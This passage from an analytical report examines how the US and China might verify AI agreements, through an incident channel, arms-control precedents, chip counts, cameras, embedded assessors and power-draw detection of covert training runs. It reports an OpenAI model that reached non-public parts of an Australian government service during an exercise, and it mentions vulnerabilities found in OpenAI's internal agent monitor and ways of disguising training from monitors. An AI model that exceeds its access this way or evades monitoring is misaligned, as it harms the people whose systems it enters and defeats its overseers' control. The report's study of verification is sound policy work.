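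Xi's visit to Washington ended on September 25 with an agreement in principle. According to the Chinese version, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026), the two countries agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to set up an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

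The White House announced the same dialogue and channel under different names, as a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", in a statement quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name is not evidence that the two governments have agreed to discuss the vastly more capable AI that MAIM is concerned with.

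Neither president seemed eager to go much further. At the time of the summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he turned down such calls a week later. Chinese officials sounded warmer but were no more specific. In October Wang Yi, the foreign minister, said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to govern AI together, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

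Bessent gave the fullest public account in a speech on November 10. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology. He added that Americans should have no illusions about their differences with China.

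Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, for about an hour. Xi called for better communication to guard against the safety risks of AI and to keep it under human control. The next day, on American television, Bessent stressed that the meeting had produced an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He said that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", according to a Reuters report, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention this understanding, the incident channel or the dialogue. The new understanding would extend the 2024 one well beyond nuclear weapons, but so far its details come from only one American official.

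Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Tariffs are likely to take up much of that meeting because the trade war truce expires on January 10, 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

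### What nobody has said about the channel

The two governments have disclosed little about how the channel would work. When they announced it, Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They also had not announced a date for the November session of the dialogue. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting and Reuters' report of Bessent's remarks afterwards do not indicate whether that session took place.

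The AI channel has a general subject but no public rules. The missile-launch agreement, by contrast, specified the kinds of missile it covered, the minimum notice and the facts each message had to contain. The centers that would send the messages already existed.

Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to a summary by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common idea of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A recent accident suggests how this could happen. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal exercise, one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's personal records, and Australia is an American ally. If an American model did the same to a Chinese ministry,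 Beijing would first see an intrusion from the United States. A prompt call from Washington could explain it, but officials who were unsure whether the event was serious enough to report might wait, and the delay would make the explanation harder to believe.

No public text provides for either country to monitor the other's data centers or to declare the locations of its own. Each government chooses what to report through the channel.

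### A first step

Supporters of an AI channel can point to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which began as a link between two offices that carried a few kinds of message. When later treaties required far more messages, the link was already working, so nobody had to build one during negotiations. An AI channel could grow in the same way, starting with notices of accidents, then adding advance notice of large training runs, and perhaps later questions about what a monitor had seen.

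Regular contact may also be useful before a crisis. As the Washington summit ended, Steve Kelly, Sylvia Mishra and Catherine Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, published a post titled *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the summit's working groups and crisis mechanisms were an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", in a report ABC News published as *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Stability that depends on two presidents getting along may end when either leaves office.

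A modest start also requires little of governments that distrust each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested, according to EconoTimes, that cooperation could begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. Former American officials made a more self-interested case in July, according to Chow's report, arguing that talks on AI safety would give Washington a view of China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument may win over skeptics in Washington, but it may also make Beijing more guarded, because Chinese officials can read it too.

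### Where self-reporting fails

Self-reporting is least reliable when a government has the strongest reason to keep quiet. After a reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on April 26, 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for more than two days. It acknowledged the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had found radioactive contamination and Swedish officials had started asking questions. Later that year, governments adopted a convention that requires prompt notice of nuclear accidents whose effects could cross a border. The convention depends on self-reporting, but radiation detectors in neighboring countries give a government good reason to comply. A secret training run releases nothing that a neighbor could detect in this way.

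The word "incident" is another problem because it suggests that something has gone wrong, such as a model breaking into a computer network or escaping its operators' control. The training run a rival fears most might go to plan. Its owner could then say nothing about it and still be using the channel as the two governments have described it.

Silence on such a channel would also give little reassurance. In the earlier invented example, one large training run in 500 was dangerous, and when good instruments raised no alarm, that chance fell to about 1 in 10,000. If the rival instead relied on the host to report, and the host would report a dangerous run only one time in ten, silence would lower the chance only to about 1 in 555.

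The two countries have also had trouble reaching each other in emergencies. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to get Chinese officials to take their calls. In August 2022, China canceled several sets of military talks because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined to speak to his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The United States might also refuse to talk if it had something to hide.

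Both arguments are partly right because they concern different dangers. A government whose model has accidentally broken into a rival's network usually wants the rival to know that it was an accident, and a working channel would help it say so quickly. But a government that hopes to gain a decisive lead doesn't want its rival to know anything. The channel could still be useful in that case if the worried side could start the conversation, for example by asking about activity at a data center that seemed unusual. Neither the United States nor China has said whether the channel may be used that way, and each would first need a way to notice such activity.

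## What could inspectors, cameras and seals at a data center show?

The most direct way to notice unusual activity at a rival's data center would be to keep people and instruments there. Arms control offers two long-running models. The United States and the Soviet Union stationed inspectors at the gates of each other's missile plants, and the IAEA uses cameras, seals and automatic instruments to watch nuclear sites between inspections. Both models deal with objects or materials that inspectors can count, weigh or measure. Inspectors could count the chips at a data center, but a training run is not an object or material of this kind.

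### Thirteen years at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Each country could station up to 30 inspectors outside one plant on the other's territory, day and night, for up to 13 years, but the inspectors could not enter the plant. In July 1988 an American team arrived at Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city with a missile assembly plant. A Soviet team went to Magna, Utah, where a factory had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile.

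The American team at Votkinsk had to make sure that no SS-20 missile left the plant inside an SS-25's canister, according to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official American history. The treaty banned the SS-20 but allowed the longer-range SS-25, which the plant went on assembling. The two missiles had similar first stages and traveled in similar canisters and railcars, but the SS-20 had two stages instead of three, and its second stage was 20 centimeters shorter.

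Soviet officials had to declare any shipment big and heavy enough to hold a banned missile before it reached the gate. The inspectors could weigh and measure every departing vehicle, but had to let the smaller ones go without looking further. They could also X-ray a missile in its canister, and eight times a year they could have a canister of their choice opened.

Random checks like these eight openings a year are much better at exposing a production program than a single act of cheating. Suppose the plant had shipped 80 canisters in a year. If one had held an SS-20, inspectors would have had a one-in-ten chance of finding it. If 20 had held SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would have been about 91 percent.

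From the first day, the Americans also patrolled the plant's 4.7-kilometer perimeter. According to *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, from the same history, they worked in pairs, and Soviet escorts attended every measurement. The inspectors recorded the results on agreed forms and compiled a monthly report, and each side kept an original. They lived in a compound of about two and a half acres and had to ask permission a day ahead to leave it. At Magna, where 400 to 500 vehicles came and went each week, the Soviet inspectors at first used a tape measure and a measuring rod.

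The X-ray machine at Votkinsk caused the most trouble. It wasn't ready until early 1990, and Soviet officials then objected to its safety procedures and to how it stored images. On March 1 they refused to let a railcar go through it. The Americans kept the car under watch in their compound until March 9, when Soviet officials removed it and sent out two more cars, all without an X-ray. The US secretary of state protested, experts from both capitals spent five days at the plant, and the machine was running by the end of the month. The inspectors lost some information during the dispute, but they had the first canister opened, which was another of their rights, and checked the other two cars by hand.

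INF monitoring ended at both plants in May 2001. American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk under START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, which had given them similar rights there since 1995. They could no longer X-ray the missiles, according to DTRA's *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a 2007 fact sheet from the Pentagon agency that supplied the inspectors. Instead they recorded a unique number from each one. In April 2001, Russia had lost its own right to monitor a plant in Utah, after the United States stopped making the monitored missile there. For more than eight years, only the Americans were monitoring a plant. Russia resented this, and when START expired in December 2009, the inspectors left. The two governments left continuous monitoring out of the next treaty.

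### How the IAEA watches between visits

The IAEA cannot keep 30 people at every nuclear site, so it combines records, visits and equipment. The state first declares how each plant is laid out, how much nuclear material it holds and what moves in or out. Inspectors then check the declared amounts themselves by counting the containers and measuring a sample of them.

Seals and cameras help keep those figures valid after the inspectors leave. An inspector can close a container with a seal that nobody should be able to open and replace without leaving a trace. The seal lets the next inspector detect entry but does not prevent it. Electronic seals also record the time of each opening. A camera in a tamper-resistant case takes pictures at set intervals or when something in view changes. If the seal is intact and the pictures show nobody touching the container, the inspector can rely on the last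 measurement without repeating it. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge.

Seals are of little use on material moving through a working plant, so the agency installs instruments there that run unattended for months, such as radiation detectors that register spent fuel as it leaves a reactor.

Some cameras and instruments send encrypted data to the agency's offices, while others store it until an inspector collects it. If a camera that stores its data recorded a diversion, the agency might not learn of it for weeks. A camera without a live connection would therefore add little lead time to an early-warning system.

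### Iran and the enrichment monitor

Iran became the main test of continuous nuclear monitoring. In a 2015 agreement with six world powers, it promised not to enrich uranium above 3.67 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent typical of weapons. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Iran also accepted unusually close monitoring, including a long-term inspector presence, electronic seals and 20 years of surveillance of key parts for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Late in 2016 the IAEA reported that all the centrifuges Iran had put into storage were under continuous monitoring, and that inspectors could visit the buildings at the Natanz enrichment site daily on request.

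That January the agency had also installed a new instrument at Natanz, the online enrichment monitor, to check around the clock that enrichment stayed within the 3.67 percent limit, according to Iran Watch's *New IAEA Uranium Enrichment Monitor to Verify Iran's Commitments under JCPOA* (2016). World Nuclear News' *Implementation day for JCPOA* describes it as sealed equipment on the pipes that carry uranium gas out of the centrifuges. A detector measures radiation from uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates. Pressure and temperature readings show the total amount of uranium gas in the pipe. Comparing the two gives the level of enrichment.

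Before this, inspectors had to take samples and wait for laboratory results. The IAEA kept taking some samples afterward because laboratory results, though slower, are more precise. An AI monitor could likewise combine faster checks with slower, more precise ones.

The arrangement began to fail after the United States left the agreement in 2018. On February 15, 2021, Iran told the IAEA that it would stop its voluntary transparency measures eight days later. The list in its letter, which an IAEA (2021) report reproduces, included modern monitoring technologies, the long-term presence of inspectors and the measures on enrichment. Under a temporary understanding, the cameras kept running, but Iran held the recordings and promised to hand them over only if it got sanctions relief. The understanding lapsed that June, the same month that an attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj destroyed one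 of the agency's cameras.

A year later the IAEA's board criticized Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared places. Iran responded by ordering the removal of 27 cameras and the online enrichment monitor. The agency had still not seen the recordings made since February 2021.

The agency still had about 40 cameras in place under Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement, and its inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants. When Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent in April 2021, inspectors confirmed it within days. But they no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran was building or where it was putting them, so they could not rule out that some had gone to a secret plant. The agency later concluded that it could not restore its continuity of knowledge about centrifuge production and would need a new baseline.

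### When the data stop

If a site sends its data live, the monitor learns at once when the data stop, but the reason may be much harder to establish. Iran announced its cut in monitoring in advance and used it as leverage in talks about sanctions, so the gap on its own was weak evidence of a secret weapons project. A broken camera and a deliberate blackout can also look alike for the first few hours. The host's behavior is then the best evidence, because a host with a broken camera has good reason to let an inspector examine it.

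The monitor can also estimate the worst that could have happened during a gap in monitoring. For Iran, this meant estimating how many centrifuges its workshops could have built, and the uncertainty grew every month. A data center allows a tighter estimate, provided that nobody has brought in more chips. At the half speed assumed earlier, the example site's 50,000 chips perform about 2.2 × 10^24 operations a day. A two-day gap could hide about 4 percent of a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and a 30-day gap about two-thirds of one. A cautious rival would assume full speed, which doubles both figures, so a 30-day gap could hide an entire run. A gap of a few days should still cause little worry.

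Chips are also easier to account for after a gap in monitoring than centrifuges made during the gap. The IAEA had no reliable figure for how many centrifuges Iran's workshops had produced. At a declared data center, the monitor would know how many chips were there before the gap and could count them again afterward. It would still not know what the chips had computed in the meantime unless the host had kept verifiable records.

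### Counting chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, describes a low-tech approach in which inspectors would visit data centers, count the chips and set up security cameras, chiefly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. The paper says governments could do this immediately if they had physical access, while most of the other methods it surveys would first need years of research and development. It also argues that closer access can often substitute for missing technology. That would let monitoring start sooner, but the hosts would have to accept more intrusive inspections.

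Inspectors could detect missing or swapped chips by checking serial numbers in a random sample of servers. The 50,000 chips at the example site might sit in 6,250 servers of eight chips each. If the owner had removed or swapped the chips in 1 percent of those servers, checking 300 of them would give inspectors about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered server. A small team could do that in a few days.

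From the chip count, the monitor can work out how much computing the site could do and how quickly it could finish a run of a given size. The count doesn't show whether such a run has begun, and it goes out of date as soon as the inspectors leave unless the chips remain under monitoring.

### Watching what enters and leaves

An arrangement like the one at Votkinsk could cover part of this. Chips arrive by truck in heavy, valuable loads, and inspectors at the gate could compare each delivery with the host's declaration and find any discrepancy the same day. This may be the earliest warning that anyone outside the building could get, because technicians need time to install and connect the chips before they can be used. But a delivery would not show whether the new chips were for training or for serving more customers, and the owner may not have decided yet.

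Watching the gate is much less useful for tracking a data center's output than a missile factory's. The inspectors at Votkinsk could ignore the work inside because a missile is no use to an army until it leaves the factory. An AI model can run in the building where it was trained, and if it leaves, it leaves as a file. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte. That file fits on a pocket-sized drive and can also travel over the site's ordinary internet connection, so inspectors could not find it by weighing and measuring what passes through the gate.

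*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than looking for secret data centers, partly because one training run could be split across many sites. A building with a few thousand chips may look harmless but could be part of such a run, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small sites as well.

Inspectors alone could not provide wide coverage. Stationing 30 of them at each of the 13 large American sites in Epoch AI's first database would take 390 people, and most AI chips are elsewhere. A wide-reaching arrangement would need cameras and instruments at most sites, with resident inspectors only at the biggest.

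### Cameras and seals on the racks

Cameras inside the building could show people removing servers, adding new ones or changing the cables that connect them between counts. With a live connection, the monitor could learn of such changes within minutes.

Seals would be harder to use at a data center than in a nuclear store. A container of uranium can stay shut for months, but AI hardware often fails. While training its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100 chips, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly because of hardware faults. At that rate, a site with 50,000 chips would have an interruption about once an hour. Technicians would open racks every day to replace parts, breaking the seals each time. The monitor would have to log each repair, check the replacement and reseal the rack, or else seal only equipment that rarely needs attention. Either way, a suspicious opening might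 not stand out among the many innocent ones.

Cameras, seals and hardware counts could give the monitor good evidence that the declared hardware is present and has not changed. An inspector in the hall could also tell from the noise and heat that the machines were working hard. But the same racks can switch from running a chatbot to training its successor without anyone moving equipment or opening a door, so cameras and seals would not reveal the switch.

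### Finding out what the chips are doing

To learn more, inspectors need access to the computing work itself. Scher and colleagues build their draft treaty around such access. They think a reliable check on how AI chips are used probably requires ongoing physical access to the chips, so inspectors would have that at first. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips would let owners use them more freely with fewer inspections. To keep monitoring manageable, the draft would gather chips into monitored facilities and forbid anyone to keep the equivalent of more than 16 H100s elsewhere.

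This goes much further than early warning requires, because the draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. Its designers think it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they say that the political will does not exist and that verification could leak sensitive information. An arrangement between two states that both intend to keep building AI would have to work with less access.

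*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes one way to use such access, called compute accounting. The host keeps a register of everything its chips do. The monitor picks some entries, reruns part of the work in another data center and checks whether the results match. It then adds up the confirmed hours of chip use to see how many of the chips' hours remain unexplained.

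Fifty thousand chips provide 36 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the monitor can confirm how 33 million of them were used, the other 3 million would be enough for about 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP at half the chips' peak speed. An owner hiding a 10^26 FLOP run in those unconfirmed hours would need about a year and a half at this one site, or less if the run were split across several sites.

The method has two weaknesses as a source of warning. It depends on a data center that both sides trust not to leak the host's work, which the two authors call a tall order. Re-running also happens after the work it checks, so inspectors might not discover a false entry until a run was well under way. If the host kept an honest register, its rival would learn of a run by the day it started, but that is a form of self-reporting, which the checks support by discouraging lies.

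Resident inspectors could also talk to the staff. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programs to be effective and see strong precedent for them. An engineer knows whether the company has started training a new model, and may say so or avoid the question in a way an inspector would notice. A good interviewer might learn in an afternoon what would take weeks to establish from records. The answer would be hard to prove to anyone else, but it could be enough for a warning. A host that feared leaks would probably insist on an escort in the room, as the Soviet Union did for measurements at Votkinsk.

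### Outside assessors at an AI company

The nearest working example in AI is at Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models. In October 2026 it announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, it lets outsiders see the information and publish their evidence and conclusions.

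Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment, office space and internal tools, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compares them to the resident examiners who work inside large banks. It cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in predefined sensitive categories, and it decides for itself what belongs in them.

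METR published its first assessment of this kind on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewing Anthropic employees about fifteen times and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

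The cause of the speed-up matters more for monitoring than the estimate. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused it. Inspectors who counted Anthropic's chips and watched its deliveries would have seen no sign of the speed-up. Yet a speed-up driven by AI is an early form of the self-accelerating AI research at the center of the MAIM argument. METR also found that AI could not yet contribute fully on its own to the most important parts of model training, so people were still heavily involved.

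METR's access had limits too. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, a broader right than the one the company described in October. The report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say which rested on redacted material, but readers have to take the underlying evidence on trust.

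Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through the work, Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. A worried rival would want that information. METR had not yet reached any conclusion, so the withdrawal is not evidence of what the check would have found. But it shows that a host can narrow an inspection after it has begun, unless its agreement with the inspectors prevents it.

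Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the risks of automated AI research, and it disagreed with METR about whether its models as of July 15 had crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that they had, though both agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. METR's judgment became public nearly four months after July 15, enough time for the 50,000-chip site to complete two runs of 10^26 FLOP.

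Other companies have let assessors in. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and found vulnerabilities in it. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors, including METR. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

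The companies invited all these assessors, and none reports to a rival state. A Chinese official who reads METR's assessment learns its conclusions but not most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic would probably have shown METR less if METR's notes were going to Beijing. The Soviet inspectors at Magna saw far less of the plant they monitored, but they could send Moscow everything they recorded.

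## What can power and cooling data show?

A host that would never let a rival's inspectors question its engineers might still accept a meter on its power cables. AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which the building has to remove as fast as the chips produce it. The power supply and the cooling plant therefore both limit how much computing a data center can do. A monitor can measure either one without reading any code, data or weights, although the readings could still help an attacker.

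### From megawatts to computing

Some of the electricity a data center draws never reaches its computers. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness, the total power a site draws divided by the power its computing equipment uses. If a site draws 140 megawatts and its computing equipment uses 126, its power usage effectiveness is 140 ÷ 126, or about 1.11. Most of the other 14 megawatts go to cooling and losses in electrical equipment.

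Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, supply the figures for estimating how many chips such a site can run. The manufacturer rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of the server's other parts. Computing equipment accounts for up to 90 percent of a site's power, which brings the total to about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 140 megawatts supports about 100,000 chips. Chips often wait for data. If these run at 40 percent of an H100's maximum of about 10^15 operations a second, a little below the half assumed in earlier examples, the site performs

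100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second.

This estimate roughly matches data from one real site. Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, has 200,000 chips and a published capacity of 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. But the estimate could be too low or too high. In a test that Vercellino and colleagues cite, an eight-chip server peaked at 8.4 kilowatts during AI training. At that level, the 140-megawatt site could run about 120,000 chips. With less efficient cooling and a power usage effectiveness of 1.5, it could run only about 73,000 chips at their rated power.

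The largest site is now about eight times as big as the example site. In early November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 at about 946 and Stargate Abilene at about 824. These figures count only computing equipment, so the comparable figure for the example site is 126 megawatts, not 140. If New Carlisle used only H100s, it would have about 800,000 and perform roughly 3 × 10^20 FLOP per second.

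Newer chips do more work per watt, however, so the conversion from power to computing capacity goes out of date. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten. If both trends continue, computing capacity per megawatt will double about every two years. A monitor that used a two-year-old conversion would then miss about half of a new site's capacity. A site with several generations of chips needs a separate figure for each, which the monitor could take from the host's declaration and an inspector's count.

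### Is the site busy, and how much is it doing?

Power data show most clearly whether a site is active. The H100s that Vercellino and colleagues tested used about 72 watts each when idle and 696 when fully loaded, nearly ten times as much. A monitor that knows how many chips a site has could hardly mistake a hall of idle chips for busy ones.

The number of operations the busy chips have performed is much harder to work out. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy that an A100, an older Nvidia chip, uses per operation. That energy depends on the format in which the chip stores numbers and on the numbers themselves, and the operations that used the most energy used about 25 times as much as those that used the least. Two very different amounts of computing can therefore use the same amount of electricity.

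They then asked how much undeclared work an owner could add before the chip's energy use became too high to come from the declared work alone. They assumed that the monitor had a perfect meter and knew which number format the declared work used. Even so, in the worst case the hidden work could equal between 41 and 116 percent of the chip's capacity. The upper figure exceeds 100 percent because a chip can perform more operations in some formats than in the declared one.

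If the monitor could also rerun the declared work on its own hardware and make several further assumptions about the hidden work, the upper limit would fall sharply, to about 6 percent. But this requires knowing the chip's clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues say that monitors have no usable way to check it today. They also measured only single chips and don't extend the calculation to a whole site.

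This margin is far too wide for enforcing a limit on training runs, but it matters less for early warning. If a site runs at a third of its capacity for months, then jumps to near its maximum and stays there, a rival has reason to ask why, even without a reliable count of operations.

### Is it training a model or serving users?

The pattern of a data center's power use from second to second is a better sign of whether it is training a model than high power use alone, because a popular chatbot can also keep a site busy. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips work on the same step, exchange their results and then begin the next step together. The chips use less power during the exchange, so the site's total power rises and falls in a regular rhythm, with each cycle taking about a second. When chips serve users, requests arrive at different moments and many of the ups and downs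 cancel out.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that training Meta's Llama 3.1 model made an entire data center's power use swing by tens of megawatts. In a study of Microsoft's cloud that Vercellino and colleagues cite, Patel and colleagues found that power use peaked within about 3 percent of the maximum rated power during training and about 21 percent below it when serving users.

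Vercellino and colleagues measured power every tenth of a second on up to 16 servers, with 64 H100s in all. When they fine-tuned a language model, adapting it to new data, the power swings grew in proportion to the number of servers, as expected if the servers were working in step. Independent swings would have grown only about threefold with eight times as many servers. The researchers used a computer model to extend their results to a whole site, which they did not measure.

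Four studies published between June and November 2026 tried to detect training automatically. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that chips report about themselves, including power, temperature and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a current probe clamped around a chip's power cables, which avoided relying on the chip's own reports. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar probe to check whether a chip was doing only its declared work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a single meter for an entire site.

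| Study | Hardware | Readings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine chip models, at most eight chips together | One a second, from the chips | 98.2 percent accuracy overall, 43–87 percent on the hardest disguised work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 10 million a second, from an outside probe, in 930 five-second recordings | 97 percent accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work |
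| Kimpson | One H200 | About 200,000 a second, from an outside probe, over 23.4 hours | Flagged at least 99.9 percent of five-second periods with training |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data center | 20 a second, from a simulated site meter | Detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate |

These results are more encouraging than the 2024 assessment in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which judged that a monitor would probably struggle to classify a hostile state's computing work from power use, though temporary access to the code might make it possible. But none of these four studies measured a working data center. The researchers tested attempts to disguise training, and although most failed or made training much less efficient, a few substantially reduced detection.

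Kimpson's check is the closest to what a declared site would need. It first records a chip doing its permitted work and later flags anything that looks different. It caught all 188 complete episodes of training that Kimpson had mixed into ordinary inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish the true rate, but at that rate a 50,000-chip site with a probe on every chip would produce more than 5,000 false alarms an hour. The monitor could ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run would set off thousands of probes together.

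The quality of the original recording matters more. When Kimpson left idle chips out of it, the detector raised alarms almost constantly while chips were idle, so the mistake was obvious. When the recording included some training, the detector could miss later training with no sign of a problem. The monitor would therefore need to be sure what the chips were doing during the recording. The model Kimpson trained was also tiny by frontier standards, with 168 million weights.

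A single meter for the whole site would be far easier to install than thousands of probes. In a simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the method still worked when the main training run used only a fifth of the power going to AI work, which suggests that a large run could be detected even at a busy site with mixed workloads. However, the simulation used their own model of inference power use, which they have not checked against real measurements. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, the false-alarm rate will be higher.

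Even a 1 percent false-alarm rate would be too high if the monitor tested each five-minute recording separately, because a site would produce about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from each day's recordings, which raised only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. At that rate, daily tests at 100 such sites would still produce about one false alarm a week.

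Some of the alarms at a real site would come from harmless work that has the same rhythm as training. A company might run a large batch of test questions through a finished model, or a scientific program might repeat the same calculation every second. Monitoring could also miss real training. In some kinds of training, a model spends much of its time generating answers for an algorithm to score, and during those periods the chips do much the same work as when they serve users. The simulation also didn't test training methods that let chips work out of step with each other.

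### Meters, utility records and satellites

A purpose-built meter gives the best data, but the host has to agree to it. In the simulation, the meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, it detected only about a third of training runs. The monitor would own the meter and seal it against tampering. The monitor would also need to place it between the batteries and the chips at any site that uses batteries to smooth its demand for the benefit of the grid, because a meter on the grid side of the batteries might show no rhythm in the power draw.

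Utilities and grid operators already keep records that a rival might obtain without the host's help, and Wasil and colleagues mention espionage as one route. Billing meters usually record energy use every 15 minutes or every hour, far too infrequently to show the repeated power swings of training. They can show that a new site has started up or that an existing one is using more power. They might also offer a weak clue about the type of work, since demand from users tends to follow the time of day and a long training run does not. But a company can run other jobs when user demand is low, which would obscure this difference. Wasil and colleagues think estimates of computing based on energy use may be accurate enough to catch only large violations.

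These records are also becoming less complete as data centers build their own power plants. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas generation dedicated to data centers. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI, which owns Colossus, is building a 1.2-gigawatt plant for its AI systems. In May 2025, the local utility said it was supplying Colossus with 150 megawatts, but aerial photographs from that spring had already shown 35 gas turbines at the site. Anyone relying on the utility's figure would have underestimated the power available there.

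A sudden change on the grid can also be misleading. In 2024, data center demand in Virginia fell by 1.5 gigawatts within 82 seconds after a power line fault, according to a report by the North American grid reliability body that Vercellino and colleagues cite. Data centers have automatic switches that disconnect them from a troubled grid to protect their equipment. A rival with only the grid's records could have thought that someone had shut down a large amount of computing.

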